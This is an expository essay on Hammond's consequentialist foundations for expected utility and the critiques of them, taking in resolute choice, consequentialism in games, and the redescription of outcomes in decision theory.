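Peter Hammond starts from what a person would do when she has to make a decision, whereas Savage asks her to rank acts that nobody could perform. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond 1988), he places conditions on behaviour in decision trees, where some choices come before a gamble and others after it. From these conditions he derives both a ranking and utilities.

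### Behaviour in every finite tree

A decision tree has decision nodes, where the person chooses, and chance nodes, where a gamble with known odds determines the next branch. Each path through the tree ends in a consequence. A *behaviour rule* specifies one or more acceptable options at each decision node.

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, explains the conditions on this rule:

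- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule covers every logically possible finite tree whose consequences come from a given list.
- *Consistency.* What is acceptable at a node depends only on the part of the tree that follows it. If we cut off that part and present it as a new problem, the same options are acceptable.
- *Consequentialism.* If two trees make the same consequences feasible, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both. In trees with chance nodes, this applies to lotteries over consequences.

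These conditions rule out cyclic choices. Suppose that someone would choose Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff. If we offer her all three cities, she must find at least one acceptable, say Cardiff. Now suppose she can either take Bangkok at once or go on to a choice between Amsterdam and Cardiff. By consistency, she would take Amsterdam at the later node, so she never ends up in Cardiff. But the same three cities are feasible, so consequentialism requires Cardiff to remain acceptable. If she had found Bangkok or Amsterdam acceptable instead, a similar tree would lead to the same contradiction.

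They also rule out incomparable options. Suppose she can't compare Cardiff with Bangkok and accepts either, even if we add £10 to Cardiff. She would always take Cardiff with the £10 over Cardiff without it. If we offer all three options, different trees lead to a contradiction:

- If she can take Bangkok at once or choose later between the two versions of Cardiff, she never ends up in Cardiff without the £10. That option is therefore unacceptable.
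- If she can take Cardiff without the £10 at once or choose later between the other two, she must go on, and she then accepts either. Bangkok is therefore acceptable.
- If she can take Cardiff with the £10 at once or choose later between Cardiff without it and Bangkok, she can reach Bangkok only at a node where she also accepts Cardiff without the £10. That option is therefore acceptable after all.

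In general, the conditions hold exactly when her behaviour maximises a complete and transitive ranking. One could object that she may have to choose between Cardiff and Bangkok with no view on how they compare. Hammond shows that accepting either option in such cases conflicts with his other conditions, but a critic who thinks incomparability is reasonable can reject those conditions instead.

### Independence from a two-stage tree

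The person with Allais's preferences ranks lotteries completely and transitively, so the arguments above do not exclude her. To do that, we need a tree with a gamble before the decision. With probability 89%, she receives a fixed prize and has nothing to decide. With probability 11%, she chooses between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of five million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Her overall lottery depends on her choice and on the fixed prize:

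| Fixed prize | If she would take the million | If she would gamble |
|---|---|---|
| **$1 million** | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| **Nothing** | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

Once she reaches the decision, she faces the same options whatever the fixed prize was, so consistency requires her to make the same choice in both cases. Now suppose she has to choose between a row's two lotteries before any gamble. The feasible lotteries are the same as in the tree, so consequentialism requires her to end up with the same one. Unless she is indifferent, she must therefore choose the left-hand lottery in both rows or the right-hand one in both. People with Allais's preferences choose the left-hand lottery in the top row and the right-hand lottery in the bottom row.

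The argument works for any lotteries x, y and z and any probability λ greater than 0. It shows that

x is at least as good as y exactly when λx + (1 − λ)z is at least as good as λy + (1 − λ)z.

This is the *independence* condition of expected utility theory. Hammond writes in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* (1996) that, in trees with known odds, the three conditions imply only a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence.

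Some rankings of this kind still have no utility function. Suppose someone always minimises her risk of death and considers money only to break ties. Option A pays £1,000 and carries a risk p of death, while option B pays nothing and carries a risk of 1%. She accepts only B when p is even slightly above 1%, but only A when p is exactly 1%. Hammond's continuity condition rules this out by requiring that an option that is acceptable as the probabilities approach a limit also be acceptable at the limit. With this condition added, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies, and an agent who meets all the conditions maximises the expected value of a utility function on consequences.

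### When the states have no given odds

Hammond also considers trees in which nature reveals something about an uncertain state whose probabilities are not given. The "consequence" of a plan is then a list of consequences, one for each state, or a lottery over such lists.

The argument for independence now gives Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose someone first learns whether the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow. If it is, she gets either a prize or nothing, as set in advance. If it is not, she chooses to bet on red or black. By consistency, she must choose the same colour whatever a yellow ball would have paid. She therefore can't prefer "red" to "black" but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as many people do.

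However, these conditions do not make utility independent of the state. Someone who wants a sun hat in the sun and an umbrella in the rain can choose that pattern in every tree that offers it. To obtain a single utility function on consequences for all states, Hammond adds a condition of state-independence and one from Anscombe and Aumann on the order of a horse race and a roulette spin. When the odds are unknown, his argument therefore requires an assumption about states, for much the same reason as Savage's does.

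Hammond has to exclude zero probabilities, even when the odds are known. Suppose that a tree yields z for certain but has another branch, with probability zero, where a person would choose between x and y. Her choice there doesn't affect the lottery that the whole tree yields, so if she looks only at consequences, she must accept both options. By consistency, she must then accept both when she faces x and y on their own. Since x and y could be any two lotteries, she would be indifferent among all lotteries. Hammond therefore removes branches with zero probability from his trees, and his theorem assigns every state a positive probability.

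### Branches that can no longer be reached

Economists who study choice over time often use "consequentialism" differently from Hammond, for the principle that a person should ignore events that could have happened but did not. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, uses the word this way and distinguishes it from *dynamic consistency*, which means carrying out one's earlier plans. The principle is close to what Hammond calls consistency, so his critics can reject "consequentialism" in this sense while accepting the condition Hammond calls consequentialism.

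The difference matters for the person with Allais's preferences. Suppose the fixed prize is nothing, and that she would take the certain million if someone offered her the later choice on its own. At the outset she would rather have a 10% chance of five million than an 11% chance of one million, so her best plan is to gamble if she reaches the later choice.

If she ignores the 89% branch once she is past it, she takes the million. Her overall lottery is then an 11% chance of a million, although she would have chosen the other lottery in a single step. She satisfies Hammond's consistency but violates his consequentialism. If she carries out her plan instead, she gets the same lottery in the tree as in the one-step choice, but her decision to gamble depends on a branch she can no longer reach. She then satisfies Hammond's consequentialism but violates his consistency.

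Wakker describes defences of each response. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra accept that the person will abandon her plan, and have her take this into account in her earlier choices. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen argue that she can carry it out. One can also deny that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) take this approach to games in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*. A player may then care about how many stages a gamble has, and so violate Hammond's consequentialism even when she makes no choices along the way.

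### Machina on risks already borne

In an example from Machina (1989), a mother has one treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is equally happy for either child to have it, but would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. This preference violates independence, which requires someone who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss between them.

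The coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin asks for another toss. If the mother ignored the first toss, she would face the same choice as before it and should agree. The loser of the second toss could then ask for a third. The mother refuses because Benjamin has already had a fair chance, even though that chance is now gone.

Machina objects that Hammond's consistency condition assumes missed chances do not affect later choices. A person who violates independence evaluates a lottery as a whole, so what she could have won on one branch may affect how much she values a prize on another, even after she learns which branch she is on. For the person with Allais's preferences, having just missed an 89% chance of a million can be a reason to choose differently from someone who never had that chance.

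Hammond can reply that the consequence should include everything that matters to the mother. Giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is then a different consequence from giving it to her outright, and the mother's behaviour is compatible with independence. This reply fits her case well because we can say that the first toss added a fair chance for both children. It is less clear what we should add to the million dollars in Allais's example.

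### McClennen and resolute choice

McClennen calls the policy of carrying out one's plans *resolute choice*. A resolute person lists all her strategies for the tree, works out the overall lottery each one produces, chooses the best, and follows it throughout. In 1956, Robert Strotz suggested that, in choices without uncertainty, people can follow such plans only if they have some way to bind themselves. Machina and McClennen think a person can follow them without binding herself.

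Wakker's numerical example shows what this involves. A coin toss determines which options are available. After heads, the person can take $40, an even chance of $100 or an even chance of $112. After tails, she can take $40 or an even chance of $100. She evaluates lotteries by a rule that distorts their probabilities, which gives these values:

| After heads | After tails | Overall lottery | Value |
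|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble for $112 | Gamble for $100 | 25% chance of $112, 25% chance of $100 | 26.0 |
| Take $40 | Take $40 | $40 for certain | 25.7 |
| Gamble for $112 | Take $40 | 25% chance of $112, 50% chance of $40 | 25.6 |
| Gamble for $100 | Gamble for $100 | 50% chance of $100 | 24.2 |
| Gamble for $100 | Take $40 | 25% chance of $100, 50% chance of $40 | 23.9 |
| Take $40 | Gamble for $100 | 25% chance of $100, 50% chance of $40 | 23.9 |

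Her best plan is to gamble whichever way the coin lands. Her preference between $40 and the gamble for $100 after heads depends on what she would have done after tails. If she would gamble after tails, she prefers to gamble after heads too (24.2 against 23.9). If she would take $40 after tails, she prefers $40 after heads (25.7 against 23.9). We therefore cannot represent her preference after heads by attaching a fixed utility to each sum of money and averaging.

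Other theorists had usually answered such questions by holding fixed what the person would have done under her original best plan. By that method, she prefers the gamble for $100 because she had planned to gamble after tails. Wakker objects that if the gamble for $112 were not available, her best plan would be to take $40 both times, so a resolute person would take the $40. He concludes that under resolute choice, the forgone decision matters as well as the forgone risk, and he allows that some readers may see this as a reason to reject resolute choice.

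Resolute choice is also hard to apply outside simple examples, because a decision today may depend on everything that could have happened in the past. Machina suggests that the influence of distant events may fade enough for us to ignore them.

### Whether the premises already contain independence

According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond hoped to resolve much of the controversy over rankings and independence by working out what follows from the almost unquestioned idea that people value acts by their consequences. Critics reply that Hammond assumes much more than that. McClennen makes a version of this charge in *Consequentialist constructions*, a chapter of his 1990 book, arguing that the way Hammond applies his principle commits him to a framework close to one with four separate conditions. These include dynamic consistency and *separability*, which requires a person to treat the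 rest of a tree as if it were a new tree.

In the Allais tree, separability and independence both mean that the fixed prize doesn't affect an agent's choice. They differ only in whether she chooses after the first gamble, as in separability, or chooses between the two overall lotteries before it. Hammond's consequentialism makes this timing irrelevant. But someone who thinks the fixed prize matters at the outset has no obvious reason to accept that it stops mattering later, so the argument is unlikely to convince her.

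In *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, Hammond and Horst Zank accept the division into separate principles. They point out that dynamic consistency, separability and the reduction of several stages to one all follow from a single consequentialist hypothesis if we apply it to subtrees as well as to whole trees. The resolute chooser, however, objects to applying it to subtrees. She agrees that only the consequences of her overall plan matter, but denies that she should evaluate the rest of the plan on its own.

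Hammond's other replies concern what happens to people who reject independence. In his 1992 paper he argues that the usual way of stating the axioms, in which a person chooses a complete plan once, hides the possibility that people change their minds. Under the main alternatives to expected utility, a person may revise her plan even when nothing unforeseen has happened. This is a problem for someone who makes plans and then ignores the branches she can no longer reach, but not for someone who can be resolute.

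By 1996 Hammond was making a more modest claim. He wrote that his arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality" (his term for maximising subjective expected utility), and show only that its critics should explain how to make decisions in trees instead of discussing single choices. Machina and McClennen do explain this, and Hammond had already exempted them from his charge that critics had not fully understood the theory. Hill (2020) disputes both sides' framing of the problem, arguing that standard treatments misstate dynamic consistency and that a better formulation removes its conflict with non-expected utility.

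The most recent version of Hammond's argument, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022), starts from an example of Savage's. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, because the extra cost seems small. But he realises he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Buying the radio would be a mistake he could foresee, unlike the bad luck of losing a sensible bet.

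Hammond calls a person's comparisons between pairs of consequences *prerational* if some behaviour rule for all finite trees can be explained as avoiding predictable regret of this kind. He proves that comparisons are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a strict version of the sure-thing principle. This version of the argument makes its appeal clearer, but the comparisons at a node still depend only on which states remain possible and which consequences lie ahead. The mother with the treat would not regret refusing a second toss, so she can reject this version for the same reason as the old one.

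### A copy of the player outside the game

The unrestricted domain causes a problem in games. To find out how Ann ranks proposing a fence against referring the dispute, we could offer her only those two strategies. Limiting her options in a decision tree would not change states such as the weather, but in a game Bob and Carol might expect Ann to behave differently and change their own strategies. We could then no longer treat their strategies as fixed states. Marco Mariotti and Pierpaolo Battigalli raised this difficulty in 1996, and Battigalli suggested a solution, which Hammond adopts in his paper on normal form games.

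We add a copy of Ann who has the same tastes and beliefs but takes no part in the dispute. The copy moves first, and the others do not learn what she has chosen. She faces a decision tree in which the states are the strategies Bob and Carol might follow, and the consequences are ones Ann could experience. Her choices affect no one else, so we can give her any tree without changing how the others play.

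Hammond then applies his theorem for one person to the copy. Her behaviour reveals a positive probability for each combination of strategies and a utility function on consequences. One of the trees we can give her offers exactly Ann's strategies, and each strategy has the same consequence in each state as it does in the game. The copy's problem in this tree is equivalent to Ann's, so consequentialism requires them to behave the same way. Ann must therefore maximise expected utility with the copy's probabilities and utilities.

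If this argument works, Ann can't have the preferences in Perea's counterexample, since no utility function on terminal histories represents them. But the copy has to choose in every tree we can construct from Ann's consequences, including trees in which the dispute ends with an agreed fence although Bob would write "hedge". Adding a copy avoids changing the game, but it brings back Savage's impossible acts when the consequences are terminal histories. Ann could be a consequentialist about her own strategies and have no view on what her copy should do in such a tree.

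The copy must also give positive probability to every strategy combination that counts as a state. Hammond suggests including at least the strategies that survive when we repeatedly delete strictly dominated ones (strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do). Suppose that Ann and Bob each write either "fence" or "hedge", want only to write the same word, and have agreed on "fence". Neither word is strictly dominated, so Ann must give some probability to Bob's writing "hedge". But game theorists usually assume that in the equilibrium where both write "fence", each player is certain of what the other will do. Hammond's justification of expected utility doesn't cover such beliefs.

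### Plans that remain optimal without expected utility

Perea's conditional preference relations allow for beliefs that give some strategies zero probability. A player may therefore reach an information set she was certain she would not reach, where she needs a new belief. A strategy is *sequentially optimal* if it is optimal, given her belief there, at each of her information sets that the strategy allows her to reach.

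In *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility*, Perea identifies basic conditions on conditional preferences that guarantee dynamic consistency, and others that guarantee a sequentially optimal strategy. Expected utility implies these conditions but is much stronger. He also shows that non-expected utility is compatible with both dynamic consistency and consequentialism in this framework.

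We can see why so little is needed by combining respect for outcome-equivalent strategies with Gilboa and Schmeidler's combination condition. This is a short reconstruction for games with perfect recall, not Perea's own proof. Suppose you plan to phone Barbara and suggest either dinner or a walk if she is friendly. If she is cold, the call ends at once, so the dinner plan and the walk plan lead to the same terminal history. You are therefore indifferent between them whenever you are certain that she would be cold.

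Suppose that you would prefer to suggest a walk after hearing her friendly voice. Your belief before the call is a mixture of what you would believe if she sounded friendly and what you would believe if she sounded cold. You prefer the plan with the walk under the first belief and are indifferent under the second, so by the combination condition you also prefer it before the call. So if your original plan was optimal, you have no reason to change it later.

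The same conditions also cover surprises. Suppose you were certain that Barbara would be cold, but she turns out to be friendly. Your original plan may contain a bad suggestion for this case, because you didn't expect to make it. We can replace it with the best suggestion under your new belief. Your plan remains optimal under the old belief, since the change affects only states to which you gave probability zero. If we work forward through the game and make such a change wherever a surprise occurs, we obtain a strategy that is optimal at every information set it allows. This assumes that you update by Bayes' rule whenever you are not surprised.

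Like Hammond's conditions, the combination condition excludes Allais's preferences. But it allows the second stallholder's preferences, although no utility table represents her rankings of the four goods. Suppose an organiser first decides whether the fair will go ahead. If it does, the stallholder and a rival choose their goods at the same time, and the rival's two options take the place of sun and rain. Before the organiser decides, the stallholder ranks her plans as she would if she learned that the fair was going ahead. If she is certain that the fair will be cancelled, she is indifferent among them.

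She never has a reason to change her plan, and she satisfies preference-based consequentialism for terminal histories. Unless she is certain of a cancellation, the lottery from any plan determines the probability she gives each of the rival's options if the fair goes ahead. Yet she has no utility table. Hammond's conditions would exclude her because they also apply to trees that mix the terminal histories of different goods in arbitrary proportions. Those lotteries never arise in her own game, and she can plan consistently in it without preferences over them.

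## What may count as a consequence

We can test whether a player is a consequentialist only once we have a list of consequences, and Perea lets the player decide what that list is. The quarrel with Barbara had two possible lists, and games that involve money usually have more.

Suppose that you and Barbara have won £10 in a raffle. The organiser either proposes a split himself or lets Barbara propose one. He would propose £2 for you and £8 for Barbara. She would propose either the same split or £2 each, with the rest going back to the organiser. You see the proposal and who made it, and then accept or refuse. If you refuse, neither of you gets anything. Accepting has these consequences under three different lists:

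| State | Your money | Money for you and Barbara | Terminal history |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Barbara proposes and keeps £8** | £2 | £2 and £8 | h1 |
| **Barbara proposes and keeps £2** | £2 | £2 and £2 | h2 |
| **Organiser proposes, Barbara would have kept £8** | £2 | £2 and £8 | h3 |
| **Organiser proposes, Barbara would have kept £2** | £2 | £2 and £8 | h3 |

If only your own money counts as a consequence, accepting every proposal brings you £2 in all four states, and refusing every proposal brings you nothing. You must then rank these two strategies the same way whatever you believe. Many people would refuse £2 when Barbara keeps £8 but accept it when she keeps £2, which would violate both forms of consequentialism.

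At the other extreme, every combination of strategies counts as a separate consequence, as in the finer structure for the quarrel. Any preferences with an expected utility representation then satisfy both conditions. The preference condition excludes no preferences, even those that no utility table represents, because each pair of a strategy and a belief induces a different lottery.

### Results, moves and moves not made

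Between these extremes, Perea uses two terms from Daniel Hausman, who took them from the economist Amartya Sen. *Culmination outcomes* are what the players end up with, such as the sums of money in the third column. *Comprehensive outcomes* also include how they came to get it, which in a game can mean the whole terminal history. If you would refuse £2 when Barbara awards herself £8, but accept the same split from the organiser, you need comprehensive outcomes to describe your preferences.

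It matters whether the theorist lists the consequences before or after she knows the player's preferences. Hausman (2006), in *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory*, warns against thinking that the utilities of prizes explain why someone likes a gamble, since those utilities only represent preferences she already has. Game theorists, however, start from utilities at the end points and work out which strategy a player will prefer. Hausman (2012), in *Game Theory and Consequentialism*, concludes that game theory is unavoidably a theory of how players form preferences among strategies. A theorist who works this way and writes only your money at the end points will wrongly predict that you accept £2 from Barbara. If she starts instead from your rankings, as Perea does, the same mistake shows up as a violation of consequentialism.

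Hammond argued in 1996 that the full set of terminal histories may be too much for a player with limited mental capacity to consider. She can merge the histories she can't tell apart, and the size of the merged groups measures how limited she is. In chess, for example, she might recognise only wins, draws and losses. This shorter list of consequences is easier to think about, but it makes the requirement that her preferences depend only on consequences harder to meet. If she would rather win by a queen sacrifice than by her opponent's blunder, she needs a list that distinguishes the two.

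Even terminal histories may leave out something that matters to you. Suppose you would accept the organiser's proposal if you thought Barbara would have kept only £2, but refuse it if you thought she would have kept £8. The terminal history is h3 in both cases. To allow for this preference, the consequence has to include a move that Barbara never made. Perea points out that Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg's 2009 model permits such preferences. The model belongs to the theory of *psychological games*, in which utility may depend on more than what the players actually do.

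### What a finer list changes

One list refines another if we can obtain the second by merging entries of the first. Refining a list can only weaken each form of consequentialism. If utilities on the shorter list represent someone's preferences, we can give each entry on the longer list the utility of the entry it merges into. And if two acts induce the same lottery over the longer list, they also induce the same lottery over the shorter one, so the preference condition on the longer list makes no demand that it did not already make on the shorter one. (Some lists do not refine each other. "How much money I get" and "who made the proposal" are an example, and a player may pass with either and fail with the other.)

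The gap between the two conditions does not shrink steadily, however. Suppose that in the neighbours' dispute Ann cares only whether the gardens end up with a fence or a hedge. Her choice affects this in only two states:

- If Bob would write "hedge" and Carol would choose a fence, proposing a hedge leads to a hedge, and her other two strategies lead to a fence.
- If Bob would write "fence" and Carol would choose a hedge, proposing a fence leads to a fence, and her other two strategies lead to a hedge.

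The preference condition requires her to favour the same result in both states. If she has a utility table, she therefore always wants a fence, always wants a hedge, or never minds which. In each case we can represent her preferences with one utility for a fence and one for a hedge, so the two conditions are equivalent here. They are not equivalent when the consequences are terminal histories, as Perea's counterexample shows. If every cell has its own consequence, they are equivalent for anyone who has a utility table.

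### Preferences that no list can accommodate

In psychological games, utility depends on players' beliefs. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced these games in 1989, and Matthew Rabin used them in 1993 to model fairness. Beckmann (2005) argues in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* that such utilities do not fit the usual reasoning about equilibrium, in which we ask what a player would gain by being the only one to depart from it.

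They do not fit an expected utility representation either. Suppose you are deciding whether to phone Barbara, and p is your probability that she will be friendly. Not phoning has utility 0, and a friendly call has utility 1. If she is cold, the call is worse the more you had hoped for, so it has utility −4p. If you are certain she will be cold, you are indifferent. If you are certain she will be friendly, you prefer to phone. But at even odds, phoning has an expected utility of ½ · 1 + ½ · (−2) = −½, so you prefer not to.

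These rankings violate Gilboa and Schmeidler's combination condition, so no utility table represents them. Refining the list of consequences does not help, because a consequence structure assigns a consequence to each combination of strategies, but your disappointment also depends on how probable you thought each combination was. You still satisfy preference-based consequentialism for terminal histories, because the lottery that results from phoning determines p.

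### Does redescription empty the theory?

The mother who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets her only treat comes from an example that Peter Diamond published in 1967. Her preference is compatible with independence only if we redescribe the consequences so that getting the treat by a fair toss differs from getting it outright. The worry is that we could defend any preference this way. If someone's choices appear to violate an axiom, we can always find some difference between the outcomes and write it into their descriptions.

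Baccelli and Mongin (2021) trace this complaint back several decades in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* Howard Raiffa wrote in 1968, about Allais's lotteries, that the drawback of such flexibility is that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky added in 1975 that, without constraints on how we interpret consequences, the theory is empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it.

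Baccelli and Mongin object partly that redescribing options saves axioms by leaving them nothing to apply to. In an example of Sen's, a polite guest never takes the largest piece of cake. She takes the middle one of three pieces, but if we remove the largest, she takes the smallest. She thus breaks the rule that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from a smaller set that contains it. If we instead describe each piece by its rank and the number of pieces on offer, such as "the second-largest of three", the two sets have no options in common, and the rule holds only because it no longer compares her two choices.

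In Perea's framework, if we redescribe consequences using the finest list, utility-based consequentialism requires only that the person has a utility table. This is much weaker than the original condition, but it still excludes the second stallholder, whose ties do not fit together, and the person with Allais's preferences.

The second exclusion may seem surprising, because philosophers often defend Allais's preferences by redescribing the consequences. They argue that someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing will regret it, while someone who would probably have won nothing anyway will not, so "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different consequences. But in the earlier table for the cautious and bold acts, both outcomes are in the same cell, the one for the bold act in state 1. Only the probabilities of the other states differ between the two choices.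 A utility table has one number for that cell, however finely we describe the outcome.

Baccelli and Mongin reach a similar result by examining worked-out theories of regret and disappointment. In the usual theories, regret depends on what another act would have yielded in the same state. Because those comparisons are the same in both of Allais's choices, they can't explain why someone would switch. Disappointment depends on what the same act could have yielded in other states, and therefore on how likely those states were. It can explain the switch, but only by violating the axiom that the redescription was meant to save.

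To see how, give a million dollars a utility of 1, five million a utility of 4.65 and nothing a utility of 0. Then subtract 1 for every million by which the prize falls short of the lottery's average:

| | Cautious act | Bold act |
|---|---|---|
| **First belief (1%, 10%, 89%, 0%)** | 1 | 0.994 |
| **Second belief (1%, 10%, 0%, 89%)** | 0.012 | 0.015 |

The person chooses the cautious act at the first belief and the bold act at the second, as Allais expected. (Baccelli and Mongin instead judge each lottery by its worst result. That rule actually favours the cautious act both times, since winning nothing is less disappointing when the average is lower.)

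### Which differences may count

John Broome answers the charge of emptiness by restricting redescription. We may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He illustrates the need for this rule with Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. His preferences are transitive if "at home instead of in Rome" and "at home instead of in the mountains" are different outcomes. For Broome, whether these outcomes differ depends on whether it is rational to care about that kind of cowardice.

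Under this rule, slamming the door on Barbara when she would have shouted may count as a different consequence from slamming it when she would not have, if it is rational to care about the difference. It probably is, since her readiness to shout is part of how she treats you. Distinguishing between slamming the door in an even-numbered minute and in an odd-numbered one would be harder to defend.

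James Dreier objects that a good reason for a preference may not be the person's own reason. If the guest with the cake never thought about politeness, her choices really are inconsistent. This suggests distinguishing outcomes only when the person actually prefers one to the other, and Dreier proposes finding out by asking her. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the available rules but doubt that it works in complicated cases. Someone with Allais's preferences might say she feared regret but not recognise the theorist's descriptions of her outcomes.

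Hammond appears to need no such rule, because he counts anything relevant as a consequence. Perea takes him to mean everything the decision maker might care about. But Hammond's wording, which Beckmann quotes, is "everything which should be allowed to affect decisions", and he leaves what that includes to "practical normative theory". He is closer to Broome on this wording than on Perea's reading, because a person may care about something that should not affect her decisions.

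*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues, more modestly and against Broome, that standard decision theory cannot be used to judge whether a description of the problem is legitimate, because it assumes that the description already contains everything relevant to the agent. This fits Perea's definition of a consequence structure as personal to the player. It also means that testing her preferences is informative only if we settle the list of consequences first, for instance by asking her what she cares about. If we lengthen the list whenever she fails the test, it will eventually exclude only people without a utility table.

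The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, responding to Baccelli and Mongin, would keep the expected utility rule and place the restriction on the utility function instead. For example, utility could depend on whether Barbara would have shouted, but the effect would have to be the same whenever you leave angrily. Schwarz accepts that defining utility only over material goods and changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

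We also have to settle how to describe the consequences before we compare decision trees. Bruno Verbeek argued in 2001 that the mother's preference for fairness conflicts with principles that Hammond relies on. He compared a tree in which the coin decides with one in which she can still overrule the coin after it lands. Beckmann replies that these trees do not have the same consequences. When the coin decides, it is fair that Abigail gets the treat because Benjamin would have got it if the coin had landed the other way. A toss that the mother can overrule does not guarantee this.

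### Outcomes that cannot occur in every state

Because fairness depends on what would have happened otherwise, it causes trouble for theories that combine consequences freely. Suppose Abigail wins the toss if the coin lands heads:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Toss** | Abigail, by the toss | Benjamin, by the toss |
| **Give it to Abigail** | Abigail, outright | Abigail, outright |
| **Give it to Benjamin** | Benjamin, outright | Benjamin, outright |

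With four consequences and two states, there are 16 functions from states to consequences, and Savage's theory requires the mother to rank them all. Only four make sense: the three in the table, and a toss in which Abigail wins on tails. The other 12 include one that gives Abigail the treat "by the toss" however the coin lands, and one that gives it to her by the toss on heads but to Benjamin outright on tails.

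The same problem arose for the wife when her husband's health was part of the consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension in Savage's theory, because the more detail we add to the consequences to make the axioms plausible, the more impossible acts the person has to rank.

Dreier thinks such acts do not matter much, but others have tried to do without them. Jeffrey's theory does not require preferences over impossible combinations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cite a 2007 result by Bradley that avoids them by adding structure to the options. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, keep Savage's approach but need only two constant acts, as long as the person prefers one to the other and we assign utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The mother has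 two constant acts, but she is indifferent between them, so she would need another, such as eating the treat herself. Their result also replaces only the assumption about constant acts, so it does not by itself explain how she should rank the impossible mixtures.

Perea's theorems apply to a fixed list of strategies, so the mother has to rank only the three acts in the table, not the impossible acts that Savage requires her to rank. But she has to rank them at every probability of heads, including probabilities at which the toss no longer seems fair. If she is certain of heads, tossing the coin amounts to giving Abigail the treat. If she is certain of tails, it amounts to giving it to Benjamin, which she likes equally well. She is therefore indifferent between tossing and giving it to Abigail when she is certain of either outcome, but she prefers tossing at even odds. This violates the combination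 condition, so no utility table represents her preferences under any list of consequences.

She has a utility table if she thinks fairness depends on the coin and not on her own beliefs. She would then value tossing a fair coin even if she knew how it would land, and we could give both outcomes of the toss utility 1 and both outright gifts utility 0. Alternatively, we could treat "a fair toss" as a single consequence and leave heads and tails out of the states. Beckmann mentions this treatment of lotteries but notes that it leaves much less for the theory to analyse, since we can no longer derive the value of the toss from the value of its results.

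A fixed list of strategies also gives us less information about utilities as the consequences become finer. In the raffle, accepting the organiser's proposal leads to h3 whatever Barbara would have proposed. If your preferences have utilities on terminal histories, this shared consequence links the two columns and fixes how their utilities compare. If we split h3 according to what Barbara would have done, the link disappears. With a separate consequence for every cell, no links remain, so it makes no sense to ask whether you would rather accept the organiser's £2 when Barbara is generous or when she is greedy. Savage can make such comparisons because he has a constant act for each consequence.
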